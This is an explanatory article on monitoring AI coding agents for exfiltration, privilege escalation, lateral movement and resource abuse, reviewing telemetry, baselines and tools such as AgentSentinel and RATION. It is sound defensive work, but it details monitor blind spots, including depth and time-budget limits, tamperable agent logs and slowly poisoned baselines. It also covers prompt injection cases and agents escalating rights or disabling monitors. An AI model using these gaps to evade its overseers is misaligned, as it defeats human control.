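# Monitoring AI agents in operating systems: detecting and scoring data exfiltration, privilege escalation, lateral movement and resource abuse

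## What the monitor watches and what the four threat categories mean

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out on a computer or network. With a coding agent, the most familiar kind, a developer types a request and the agent reads files, runs commands and fetches web pages until it finishes or gets stuck. A runtime monitor is a separate program that records what the agent does, compares the record with what that agent normally does and is permitted to do, and raises an alert when the difference looks dangerous. It can sort what it finds into four threat categories: data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go), privilege escalation (gaining rights the task did not require), lateral movement (reaching other machines or accounts) and resource abuse (using the owner's computing power or money for something else).

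This kind of monitor is modeled on endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records activity on a computer and blocks or reports what resembles an attack. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that applications built on language models need their own EDR. Because testing and filtering will never remove every failure, they argue, operators should expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to notice them. They add that attacks on a language model often show up only in context, whereas ordinary software faults tend to show explicit symptoms. It is a position paper that argues for monitoring more than it measures how well monitoring works.

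### How an agent acts on an operating system

A language model cannot act on a computer by itself. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, point out that such a function has no side effects and that its definition does not include actions.

An agent acts through a loop run by ordinary software called the runtime. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a shell command. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which picks the next call. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems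 (AOS)*, recommend treating the model's output as a proposal and keeping it separate from execution. This suits a monitor well because nothing happens to the computer until a tool runs.

When a tool runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own ID number, a parent process that started it, and a user account that it runs under. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces permissions, the rules on which accounts may read, change or run a given file. To use the disk or the network, a process must send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses based on the process's account.

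A new process normally runs under its parent's account, which causes most of the difficulty in monitoring agents. If a developer named Dana starts an agent, then the agent, the shell it opens and every command in that shell all run as Dana. The kernel therefore lets the agent open Dana's tax return, just as it lets her text editor open it.

Li and colleagues compare this to ring 0, the processor mode in which the kernel runs without restriction. The comparison is loose, because an agent that Dana starts still has the limits of Dana's account, and a sandbox or an approval prompt can restrict it further. But the agent has no second level of authority inside it that would make text from a web page count for less than Dana's request. Li and colleagues looked for 116 operating-system mechanisms in agents and judged 65 missing, most of them protections.

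They also ran experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks sat in individual tools and not in the process as a whole. When the file tool refused a write, the agent could still make it through the shell. This matters for where to put a monitor, because one that reads only the file tool's log would record the refusal and miss the write.

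Watching only the processes has the opposite weakness. Sharma and Shah write that a process represents an execution context and its use of resources, but cannot represent intent, delegation or compliance with policy. They want the record to include what the agent observed, the action it proposed, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result. The monitor therefore needs both views, along with the scope of the task, which neither view contains. The scope is the data, systems and actions that the current task permits. Dana's account may well have the right to read the payroll folder, but "Fix the login page" does not put payroll in scope, and the kernel has no access to that information.

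### Five steps, and one harmless upload

The monitor records activity, compares it with a baseline, assigns a threat category, computes a risk score and responds. An example of an ordinary upload, with illustrative figures, shows each step.

Dana asks her agent to run the test suite and put the report in her team's cloud storage. The agent runs the tests, then proposes a shell command that copies one file to the team's storage folder, and the shell tool runs it.

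The monitor collects telemetry, or records of what happened on a system. The agent's side provides the tool call with the full text of the command. The operating system provides records of a new process, the opening of the report file, and a network connection that carries 40 megabytes to the storage provider. The new process is an upload program started by a shell, which the agent started, and all three run under Dana's account.

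The monitor compares the agent's activity with a baseline, which describes what the agent normally does. This agent contacts the same provider most weekdays but has never sent more than 5 megabytes at once, so this larger transfer is an anomaly even though its destination is normal. An anomaly is only a departure from the baseline and may be harmless. In this case, the transfer was larger because the tests had started to save screenshots.

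The monitor assigns the event to a candidate category, here data exfiltration, because data left the computer. At this step, the category records only which threat the event would be if it were one. The monitor has not yet judged whether it is a threat.

A risk score ranks a case by how likely it is to be a threat and how much harm it would do. Dana's case scores 8 out of 100 because her request named the destination, the storage belongs to her team, and the file holds test output and no customer records. Only the file's size suggests a threat.

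The monitor's response depends on the score. Dana's company sends an alert at 60 and blocks at 90, so at 8 the monitor only keeps the record. An alert here would have been a false alarm, meaning an alert on activity that was permitted and harmless. The right values for the two thresholds depend partly on which detection rules agents trigger during ordinary work.

### The four categories

*Data exfiltration* is moving data to a place or party not authorised to receive it. If Dana's agent copies a table of customer addresses to a stranger's storage account, that is exfiltration. Uploading Dana's test report is not, although both uploads can use the same program, provider and number of bytes. A monitor that stores only the provider's host name can't tell them apart. MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists transfer to another account on the same cloud service as a technique.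 According to ATT&CK, popular web services also give an attacker cover, because computers on the network probably connect to them already and the firewall may let the traffic through.

*Privilege escalation* is gaining or using rights beyond those granted for the task. When an installation is failing, an agent might edit the file that lists who may run commands as administrator, so that its later commands run with full rights and no password. The near miss is an agent that runs one installation command as administrator after Dana asked for the package and approved the command. In both cases, the telemetry shows a process with administrator rights. Escalation can also stop short of full administrator rights. *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, includes in its examples of elevated access a user account that can reach one specific system or perform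 one specific function.

*Lateral movement* is going from one system or account to others that the task does not cover. For example, an agent asked to debug a script on Dana's laptop finds a login key in her home folder and uses it to open a session on the production database server. If Dana had asked it to deploy the script to a test server, logging in there with the same key would look similar but would not be lateral movement. Valid keys and standard tools don't show that the activity is safe. MITRE ATT&CK notes that attackers may use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools instead of their own remote-access software, because this can be stealthier.

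*Resource abuse* is using computing power, storage, network capacity or paid services for something the owner did not authorise. The standard example is mining cryptocurrency on a company's cloud machines. An agent that keeps every processor core busy for an hour because Dana asked it to compile a large project is not abusing resources, but its activity looks much like mining on a graph of processor load.

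In all four categories, the near miss differs from the threat in authorisation, and often in nothing else that the operating system can detect. One event can also fit several categories, which requires separate rules.

### Where the categories sit in ATT&CK

MITRE (2026), which runs ATT&CK, describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is the attacker's goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE ATT&CK's October *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the Enterprise part of the catalogue. Older sources count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment until version 19, as MITRE ATT&CK's April *Updates* (2026) explains.

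Three of the monitor's categories share their names with tactics. The fourth, resource abuse, corresponds most closely to a single technique under the tactic Impact, which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data.

| Monitor's category | Closest ATT&CK entry | Where the monitor's definition reaches further |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Exfiltration (TA0010), a tactic | Includes transfers that nobody meant as theft, such as a log file posted to a public site for convenience |
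| Privilege escalation | Privilege Escalation (TA0004), a tactic | Includes the use of rights the account already holds, when the task does not need them |
| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement (TA0008), a tactic | Starts at the edge of the task's scope, even where no attacker has a foothold |
| Resource abuse | Resource Hijacking (T1496), a technique under Impact (TA0040) | Includes waste that profits nobody, such as a runaway loop of paid calls |

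The entries in the last column differ because ATT&CK describes adversaries, so it assumes someone who wants to steal or break in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) lists mining cryptocurrency, selling bandwidth to proxy networks, generating text-message traffic for profit and sending spam through cloud messaging services. A confused agent that retries a paid service ten thousand times overnight does none of these, but its owner still has to pay for the calls. According to the same entry, preventive controls do not easily stop this kind of attack because it abuses legitimate system features. Defenders therefore have to rely more on detection.

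ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue for AI systems, also has an exfiltration tactic, but MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration* defines the ATLAS tactic as the theft of AI artifacts or other information about the AI system. Exfiltration of customer records from Dana's laptop belongs under the ATT&CK entry.

The four categories are a working selection and somewhat uneven in scope, since three are whole tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and resource abuse corresponds to a single technique, Resource Hijacking. They leave out credential theft, where an agent collects passwords or keys, and command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. They also leave out persistence, where something such as a scheduled job preserves an attacker's access, although MITRE ATT&CK says that escalation techniques often overlap with it. An agent that does serious harm by wiping a project folder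 also fits none of the four, because they omit destruction, which MITRE ATT&CK lists under Impact, the same tactic as Resource Hijacking.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a partial measure of how much these four categories omit. It maps onto ATT&CK 13,873 observations of activity by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Exfiltration made up 2.8% of the observations, the whole Impact tactic, which includes resource abuse, another 2.8%, privilege escalation 2.4% and lateral movement 0.7%. Together that is 8.7%, less than Defense Evasion alone. The observations cover what attackers used a model for, much of it writing malware before an attack, so they are a poor estimate of what a monitor would see on a company laptop. They are still a reason not to treat the four categories as full coverage. For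 example, about 55% of the accounts used the model for impairing defences, and none of the four categories describes an agent switching off its own monitor.

Behaviours that the four categories omit are best treated as evidence of a possible threat. If an agent reads a login key that its task does not need, that is a good reason to watch for lateral movement soon afterwards. If nothing further happens, the monitor should record the event as an uncategorised anomaly rather than assign it to the closest category.

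Guru and colleagues found that version 18 of ATT&CK had no identifiers for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together without a human, the ability that set their highest-risk attacker apart. MITRE later added AI-focused techniques in the October 2026 release.

### Category and cause

A threat category describes what happened but not why, and the reason is harder to infer from an agent's actions than from those of conventional malware.

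Suppose Dana's agent packs a project folder into an archive and sends it to a storage account outside the company. This may be the result of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in material it reads, such as a web page. Dana may also have requested the transfer herself because she is about to join a competitor. Or she may have asked the agent to share the folder with a colleague, and the agent used an outside service after the company's server rejected the upload. Finally, the account may belong to a contractor the company approved last week, in which case the transfer is an ordinary task and not exfiltration. The process, the file access and the connection can look the same in all four cases.

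Each of these is plausible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email search that returns a message asking the agent to delete a project folder "to clear the cache". The 832 banned accounts show that malicious users exist, and 80% of those accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent, but the count doesn't measure how often employees turn a company's own agent against it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions that start with the model itself, including reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified objective) and the subversion of control measures.

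Some threat lists mix causes with effects. The one that Zhang and colleagues use has fourteen categories, including prompt injection, which is a cause, and sensitive data leakage, which is an effect. An injected instruction that leaks customer records belongs in both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some attack vectors span several categories. The overlap matters little for their purpose, which is deciding which logs to keep, but it complicates scoring. A monitor could count one case twice, or file two identical leaks under different categories because an analyst knew more about one of them.

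The threat category and the cause are better recorded in two separate fields. The monitor can often fill in a candidate category within seconds from telemetry and scope, which is enough to choose the immediate response, such as cutting the connection. The cause usually takes longer to establish because it depends on what the user asked for and what the agent had read before it acted, so the first entry will often have to be "unknown". The cause determines what people do afterwards. After a prompt injection, they look for the planted text and for other agents that read it. If the user was malicious, they close the account. If the agent did something nobody requested, they tighten the limits on its tools. If an ordinary task set off the alert, they correct the baseline or the recorded scope.

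## Collecting the evidence and setting a baseline for each agent

No single log establishes both the category and the cause, so the monitor has to join records from the operating system, the cloud provider and the agent's runtime before it can compare the agent's activity with a baseline. Each source has gaps that the others only partly fill.

### Three layers of telemetry

*Kernel events* show what processes do. On Linux, many monitors collect them with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. An operator attaches a program to a specific point, such as the system call that opens a network connection. The kernel checks that the program will finish and will touch only memory it may use. The program then runs whenever a process reaches that point, and copies details such as the process ID, account and destination address into a buffer that software outside the kernel reads.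 An eBPF program attached where the kernel makes its permission decisions can also refuse the operation.

Agents can't easily avoid the kernel layer, because a process must go through it to reach the disk or the network. But kernel records show little about what an action means. Programs usually encrypt their traffic before handing it to the kernel, so a network probe records the address and byte count but not the content. If an agent tells a cloud provider to copy a customer database from one account to another, only a short request leaves the laptop. Host probes also don't cover the kernel inside a virtual machine. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a Windows detector that missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that Windows runs as a virtual machine.

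*Identity and cloud audit logs* cover much of what happens away from the laptop. The company's sign-in service records who logged in, from which address, and which access tokens it issued. Cloud providers record the account, the operation and the resource for each call to their services. These logs would show the copied database, but they would name only Dana's account and network address, not the process that made the call. Some providers record reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns on that logging. Entries can also arrive minutes late, after an upload has finished.

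*The agent's own record* holds the user's request, the text that the agent read, and each tool call with its inputs and result. It is usually the only layer that contains both the request and any planted instruction, so it is the main evidence of what caused the agent's actions. It often omits what the tool did next. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran "task head -n 1 /tmp/test1", which looks like a command to view the first line of a file. The tool named "task" was a script that executed each of its arguments, so the command could have run the file. Similarly, an agent's log may show only a mouse click at certain screen coordinates, while the operating system records that a browser started.

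This record is also the easiest to tamper with. If the runtime writes it to a file in Dana's home folder, an agent running as Dana can edit that file, so the runtime should send each entry to another machine immediately. An agent that Dana installed without telling anyone will probably send the company no record.

### From a connection back to a request

Dana's upload of her test report shows how to join the layers. The times and process numbers are illustrative.

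At 14:02:09, a kernel probe records that process 4127 opened a connection to a network address. Thousands of websites may share that address, but the monitor's table of recent name lookups shows that the laptop had just received it when looking up the storage provider's name. The process records show that 4127 is an upload program whose parent is a shell, and that the shell's parent is the agent's runtime. The monitor stores each process's start time with its ID because operating systems reuse IDs. All three processes belong to the login session that Dana opened that morning.

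The runtime's record shows a shell call that began at 14:02:08, with a command that matches the upload program's command line. Matching by time and text becomes unreliable if the agent runs several similar commands at once. A better method is for the runtime to give each tool call an ID and put it in the environment variables, the settings that a process normally passes on to the processes it starts. The 14:02:08 call belongs to the conversation in which Dana asked for the tests and named the destination. The provider's audit log shows an upload of the same size, at the same time, to the team's folder. Without that log entry, the monitor could not rule out that the upload went to a stranger's account at the same provider.

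The chain of parent processes breaks when a process passes work to another that is already running. If the agent schedules a job for midnight, the system's scheduler starts the job and becomes its parent. The same happens when the agent passes work to a container service or a browser that was already open. A process can also outlive its parent, and Linux then assigns it a new one. A monitor that records every process start will still have the original parent, but one that lists the running processes once an hour may not.

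Stored name lookups also disappear quickly. Canale and Soulis's detector scans each laptop hourly and relies on the lookups that Windows has stored. When a provider used a shared content-delivery network, the detector could attribute a connection to it only during the one to five minutes that Windows kept the provider's name.

### Agents that share a person's account

On the laptop, the process tree separates what Dana types from what her agent does. Most other records don't make this distinction. If a cloud log shows that Dana's account deleted a backup, Dana could have done it in her browser, or her agent or a thief could have done it with her credentials. The tools an agent adds can have the same problem. Canale and Soulis note that local tool servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, run with the user's permissions.

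Giving the agent a separate identity, with its own operating-system account and cloud credentials, removes much of this ambiguity. The credentials also record the person it is working for. Security staff can then identify the agent's actions at every layer. The company can deny the agent rights that Dana has, so that the kernel blocks its access to the payroll folder. If something goes wrong, security staff can disable the agent without locking Dana out of her work. The agent's baseline also no longer reflects Dana's habits.

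The benefit depends on keeping the agent's credentials separate from Dana's. If the agent can read a login key in Dana's home folder, it can again log in as Dana on any server that accepts the key, so the monitor should record every switch from the agent's account to a person's. Ten agents that share one service account are nearly as hard to tell apart as Dana and an agent that uses Dana's account. A separate account also doesn't show whether an action was within the scope of the request. To check that, the monitor needs the request itself, ideally linked to credentials that expire when the task ends.

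### How AgentSentinel joins system events to the task

Hu and colleagues' AgentSentinel combines kernel events with the agent's own record and can stop an operation before it happens. It uses eBPF, with 16 probes that record when processes start, signal each other and exit, when they open, remove or rename files, and when they make or accept network connections. Other probes record name lookups, which AgentSentinel uses to build its table of addresses. It records when a process opens a file for reading or writing, but not each write, because saving one large file can produce a great many events. Its records therefore don't show how much of a file changed.

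Before the task starts, the agent's runtime registers its process ID with a monitoring server, and AgentSentinel then traces that process and all its descendants. The runtime also sends the conversation to the server before each tool call. The protocol has no command for turning off tracing, so an agent influenced by an attacker can't disable it that way.

When a traced process attempts a sensitive operation, AgentSentinel pauses the process and checks fixed rules first. If the rules don't decide the case, it looks for an earlier approval in a cache. Approvals can last for one use, for the current task or for all tasks, and a change of task clears the first two kinds. If there is no cached approval, a language model receives a summary of the task and the chain of processes leading to the operation, with their commands, files and connections, and decides whether the process may continue. In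 a run of 60 tasks, AgentSentinel paused 4,990 operations. The rules decided 56% of them, the cache 14% and the language model 30%.

Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios, with four models that were current in early 2025. It defended successfully in 79.6% of cases on average, from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without system tracing, when the language model reviewed only the conversation and the tool calls, the average was 29.2%. This is good evidence for collecting system traces as well as conversations and tool calls, although the same team designed both the attacks and the defence.

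AgentSentinel wrongly blocked harmless operations in 10.8% of tasks and missed attacks in 4.2%. (The paper's table of definitions swaps these two measures, but its discussion of individual cases shows which is which.) Most of the wrong blocks involved installing software, which needs administrator rights. Every scenario contained an attack, so the figures do not measure how often AgentSentinel raises false alarms in ordinary work.

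Two of the missed attacks got through because AgentSentinel paused processes only down to the fourth level of the process tree, counting the agent as the first, and the malicious process was at the fifth. AgentSentinel logged the event but did not stop it. Any builder of such a monitor will have to choose this depth limit. AgentSentinel also has a time budget for checking, 110 seconds in these tests, so that tools do not time out. Once a process has used up its budget, AgentSentinel only logs what the process does, and an attacker might exploit this by generating a lot of harmless activity first.

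### Why behaviour needs an identity attached

AgentSentinel can identify the agent's process because the runtime registers it. A monitor has to detect an unregistered agent from the machine's activity. Looking for typical agent behaviour, such as a program that holds an encrypted connection to a remote service and runs shell commands, would also flag software installers and build tools, which routinely do the same.

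Canale and Soulis describe the problem of "behavioural twins". If an agent polls a language model and passes commands to a shell, replacing the model with another online service, such as a package index, produces an ordinary automation script with the same process tree and connection pattern. A rule based only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two programs, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the script.

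To distinguish programs that behave alike, Agent Detector also checks the names of the software and the remote service. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for language-model services. It reports a probable agent when a process connects to a known model service and has a shell among its descendants. It also checks configuration files, installed software and Windows' record of past programs, which can reveal an agent that is not running at the time.

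Agent Detector was tested five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every benign twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. In a separate timing experiment, it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. Its main rule misses agents that start no shell because their tools run inside their own process, and agents that reach a model through a relay the catalogue doesn't list.

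As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, the test is too small to rank detectors. It also doesn't rule out telling an agent from a script by behaviour, since a more elaborate detector might use the characteristic rhythm of a model's replies. But their simpler point also applies to the rest of the monitor. A baseline should record who acted, which service was at the other end, how often, and how much. For example, "40 megabytes to the team's folder" and "40 megabytes to an unknown account" should be separate entries.

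### A baseline for each agent and task type

The monitor needs a separate baseline for each combination of agent and task type, such as "Dana's coding agent, running tests". An agent that answers email behaves very differently from one that compiles software, so a shared baseline would be too loose for one and too tight for the other. The same problem arises when a single agent does both jobs.

Part of an agent's baseline is lists, such as the programs the agent starts, the accounts it uses and the destinations it contacts. For each item on these lists, the monitor checks whether it is new and, if not, on how many separate days it has appeared. The rest of the baseline is quantities, such as megabytes sent, files opened or processes started, which need a rule for how much is too much.

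One such rule is the robust z-score:

robust z-score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / median absolute deviation

The median is the middle value of the history, and the median absolute deviation is the median distance of the past values from it. The factor 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, which counts standard deviations from the mean. It comes from the normal distribution, where half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean.

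Suppose the agent's last nine uploads were 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 megabytes. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Dana's upload of 40 megabytes then scores 0.6745 × (40 − 3) / 1, or about 25. A common cut-off is 3.5, which here is an upload of about 8.2 megabytes.

The median is useful because a few extreme values barely move it. Suppose the history also contains a theft of 200 megabytes that nobody noticed. The robust z-score of Dana's upload is still about 25. But the theft raises the mean to 22.7 and the standard deviation to about 60, so the ordinary z-score drops to about 0.3 and the upload would look normal.

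The formula fails when at least half of the past values equal the median, because the median absolute deviation is then usually zero. This is common with rare events. If an agent almost never runs a command as administrator, most of its counts are zero, and it makes more sense to treat any such command as new. File sizes and byte counts tend to include a few very large but legitimate values, and taking logarithms before computing the score usually helps.

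A percentile threshold is simpler than a robust z-score. The monitor sorts the past values and sets the limit at the value that 95% of them do not exceed. With 40 past runs, the limit is the 38th smallest value, so at most two runs lie above it. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the data and is easy to understand. But it ignores how far a value exceeds the limit. If the limit is 5 megabytes, 6 megabytes and 400 megabytes both count as over. A monitor can use the percentile to decide which runs to examine and the robust z-score to describe how unusual they are.

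### RATION: limits learned from similar tasks

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built around percentile limits. The system checks each tool call before it runs, mainly to stop prompt injection. Its rules come from past runs and the user's request.

For the part based on past runs, a language model sorts earlier requests into a few task categories according to what the user wanted. For one set of coding tasks, the categories were quick computation, web retrieval and project maintenance. For each category, RATION lists every tool that appeared in the past runs and sets limits on the total number of tool calls, the number of write or execute calls, and the number of tokens. Write calls change stored data, and execute calls start an interaction with an outside party. Each limit is the 95th percentile of the past runs, or the maximum if there are fewer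 than 20 runs. Requests that fit no category go into a fallback category, which permits every tool and uses the loosest of the limits.

A language model classifies each new request and extracts any explicit constraints. These may be permitted values (send the report only to this address), a limit for a single action (no more than $200 per transfer) or a limit for the whole task (no more than three emails). A fixed program then enforces the rules without using a language model. It compares each proposed call with the rules and updates the running totals, without combining them into a risk score.

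RATION intervenes in two ways. If a call breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that is not on the list, RATION blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would exceed one of the three learned limits, RATION holds it, multiplies that limit by 1.5, and asks the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. With a limit of 12 write calls, for example, RATION holds the thirteenth and raises the limit to 18. If the agent still considers the call necessary, it can propose the call again, and the call will go through unless it breaks another rule. An agent that persists will therefore get past the learned limits, though with repeated interruptions.

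Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads. DTap, the hardest, covers 14 kinds of work. The table gives percentages without RATION, then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 → 16.5 | 65.7 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 63.3 |
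| AgentDojo | 62.5 → 0.0 | 58.2 → 76.9 | 86.0 → 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 59.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |

RATION stopped most attacks with little disruption to ordinary work. A defence that fixes the agent's tools in advance lowered the attack success rate on DTap further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks while under attack.

The near-perfect results need context because Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model, on every benchmark except DTap. When they ran the newer GPT-5.4 with no defence, almost no attacks succeeded on AgentDyn or AgentDojo. DTap, which they ran with GPT-5.4, is the better guide, and its results are weakest in some of the areas closest to this monitor's job. With RATION in place, 35.3% of attacks on coding tasks and 23.0% of those on file-system tasks still succeeded. One likely reason is that RATION works on tool calls, and a shell is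 a tool that accepts free-form commands. Du and colleagues note that such tools give the rules less to work with.

They also added the controls one at a time, which shows how much the baseline contributed. On AgentDyn, the constraints from the user's request reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool list brought that down to 5.9%, and adding the three learned limits brought it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the learned limits made no difference to attacks. So most of the protection came from knowing what the user had asked for. Setting limits for each category instead of each whole domain also helped only a little, reducing successful attacks on AgentDyn from 2.1% to 1.4%.

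The learned limits may be more useful against problems that no attacker caused. In a small test with 12 web tasks, the requested page returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs, mostly by searching parts of the site it had not been asked to visit. With RATION, the rate fell to zero. Each extra attempt looked reasonable on its own, and only the total was unusual compared with earlier tasks.

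An operating system monitor can apply the same method to bytes sent, servers contacted or hours of processor time. It can get all three from kernel events, even when the agent does everything through a shell.

### Why exceeding a limit should prompt a question

Each 95th-percentile limit will flag about 5% of harmless tasks, provided that new tasks resemble the old ones and the history is long enough. With three limits, the share of harmless tasks that exceed at least one is about 5% if the same long tasks exceed all three, 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if the three quantities are independent, and 15% if each limit flags different tasks. A task with many tool calls tends to use many tokens too, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 15%. This range is calculated, not a measured result from RATION.

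A team whose agents run 200 harmless tasks a day would then see between 10 and 30 of them exceed a limit. Blocking them would stop this work halfway, and people would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off. Asking the agent to reconsider takes a few seconds and some tokens. This fits the table above, where RATION barely changed the share of DTap tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

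The agent's answer may be unreliable because it comes from the same model that may be following planted instructions. That is a reason to keep hard blocks for clear violations of scope, such as an email to an address the user never mentioned, and to use learned limits for everything else. A person can answer instead when one is available, although each question takes some of their attention.

### When the baseline is wrong

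A *new agent* has no history from which to set limits, and a short history helps little. With nine past runs, the limit is the highest of the nine, and the chance that the next harmless run exceeds it can be as high as one in ten. Three such limits could flag up to 30% of harmless tasks. The monitor can borrow the baseline of a similar agent, or a language model can invent realistic requests for the agent to run before it starts real work. When Du and colleagues tried invented requests, the share of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. But on ASB, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 80.0% to 48.3%, so invented requests can leave out tools or amounts of work that real tasks need. Until an agent has a few dozen real runs of each task type, the monitor should rely mainly on scope and treat the learned limits as provisional.

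A model update can make a good baseline obsolete. Suppose the old model typically needed 12 tool calls per task and the limit was 20. If the new model checks its work more carefully and typically needs 22, more than half of all tasks will exceed the limit even without an attack. A drop to 5 calls is harder to notice, and it gives an attacker room for 15 extra calls under the old limit. Changes to the agent's tools or standing instructions can have the same effect. The monitor should therefore store the model version and configuration with every baseline. Before an update, the operator can run a fixed set of reference tasks on both versions to measure how much the baseline quantities change.

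*Misuse in the history* is the hardest problem, because the monitor will learn it as normal. Du and colleagues built their limits from runs that they knew contained no attacks, but a company cannot assume this of its own logs. The robust z-score works reasonably well as long as only a small minority of runs are bad. A 95th-percentile limit can fail once bad runs exceed 5% of the history, so with fewer than 20 runs, a single bad one can set the limit. A list of every tool that has ever appeared will include any tool an attacker used even once. An attacker can also raise the volume slowly, so that each day looks much like the one before.

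Several precautions reduce this risk. An analyst can review the largest values in each baseline before it takes effect and remove any runs that are under investigation. The monitor can treat a new destination or tool as normal only after it has appeared in several separate tasks. Runs in which the monitor raised a limit should stay out of the history until someone has checked them. The operator can also keep an old copy of the baseline and compare it with the current one every few months to detect a slow increase. None of these precautions helps if the misuse was there from the start. If an agent has mined cryptocurrency every night since its installation, mining is part of its baseline, and the monitor can detect it only by checking the activity against what the owner authorised.

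## Recognising data exfiltration

The monitor needs more than a departure from the baseline to judge whether data reached someone not authorised to receive it. It also needs information about what left the computer, where it went and whether the task required sending it.

### Five signals

*Outbound volume* shows how much data left, but not what it was. The kernel's network events give the number of bytes each process sent. For example, if the agent's hourly outbound traffic has a median of 40 MB and a median absolute deviation of 10 MB, an hour in which it sends 900 MB has a robust z-score of 0.6745 × (900 − 40) / 10, or about 58. The usual cut-off of 3.5 corresponds to about 92 MB, so this hour deserves attention, but a backup of the same size that Dana requested would get the same score.

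Suppose that in an otherwise typical hour the agent sends a stranger a 2 kB file containing the password to the production database. The hour's total rises from 40 MB to 40.002 MB, and the robust z-score from 0 to about 0.0001. The agent would have to send the file about 26,000 times in that hour to reach the cut-off. A lower cut-off wouldn't help, because the typical hourly variation is 5,000 times the size of the file.

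*A new or unapproved destination* can reveal exfiltration, for example when an agent sends a file to a server it has never contacted. DNS lookups and connection records supply the host name, which can be checked against a list of hosts approved by the company or for the task. Legitimate work also produces new destinations, such as when the agent installs a package from an unlisted download server.

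*The sensitivity of what the agent read beforehand* shows whether it had anything worth stealing. File-open events supply the path, and cloud audit logs can record reads of database tables, but neither shows how sensitive the content is, so someone has to label it in advance, usually by location or file name. A common harmless case that looks like exfiltration is an agent reading a login key because it needs to log in.

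If an agent runs in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, a sensor outside may miss its file reads. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, an advisory from the monitoring software vendor DTEX, recommends watching for the earlier step of connecting the machine's folders to the container. This can reveal preparation for theft, but a coding agent in a container also needs access to its project folder for legitimate work.

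*Compression or encoding before sending* may show that someone is preparing data for transfer. Process records contain the command line of the archiving or encoding program, and file events show the new archive. Thieves compress data to make it smaller and encode it so that searches for recognisable text miss it. But developers also compress files when they package a release, and many web services take attachments in base64, which represents binary data as text. The signal is weak by itself and matters mainly because the archive no longer matches the original file in size or content, which makes the theft harder to trace.

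*An export to public or external storage* is the most direct of the five signals. The cloud provider's audit log can show both the source table and the bucket (a cloud storage container) that received the data, while the laptop's own traffic shows almost none of this. Legitimate work, such as publishing an open dataset or sharing files with a contractor, leaves the same kind of record.

### Google's exfiltration detectors

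Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors for agents that run on Google's hosting service. Five look for exfiltration in the audit logs of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and Cloud SQL, its managed database service.

| What the agent did | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Saved BigQuery data outside the organisation, for example by copying a table | High |
| Exported Cloud SQL data to the organisation's own publicly accessible bucket | High |
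| Exported Cloud SQL data to a bucket outside the organisation | High |
| Extracted BigQuery data to a bucket that is public or outside the organisation | Low |
| Tried to access BigQuery data behind a protected network perimeter | Low |

The default severity for an export to a public bucket is High for Cloud SQL and Low for BigQuery, although the data is equally exposed in both cases. The overview does not explain the difference. A company that keeps these defaults may investigate a BigQuery leak later than an identical one from Cloud SQL.

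A sixth exfiltration detector watches the processes inside the agent's container and reports any tool for copying files to another machine. Google Cloud notes that attackers can also use such a tool to move laterally or bring in malware, and lists no default severity for this detector. The process watcher can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss a quick upload at the beginning of a run.

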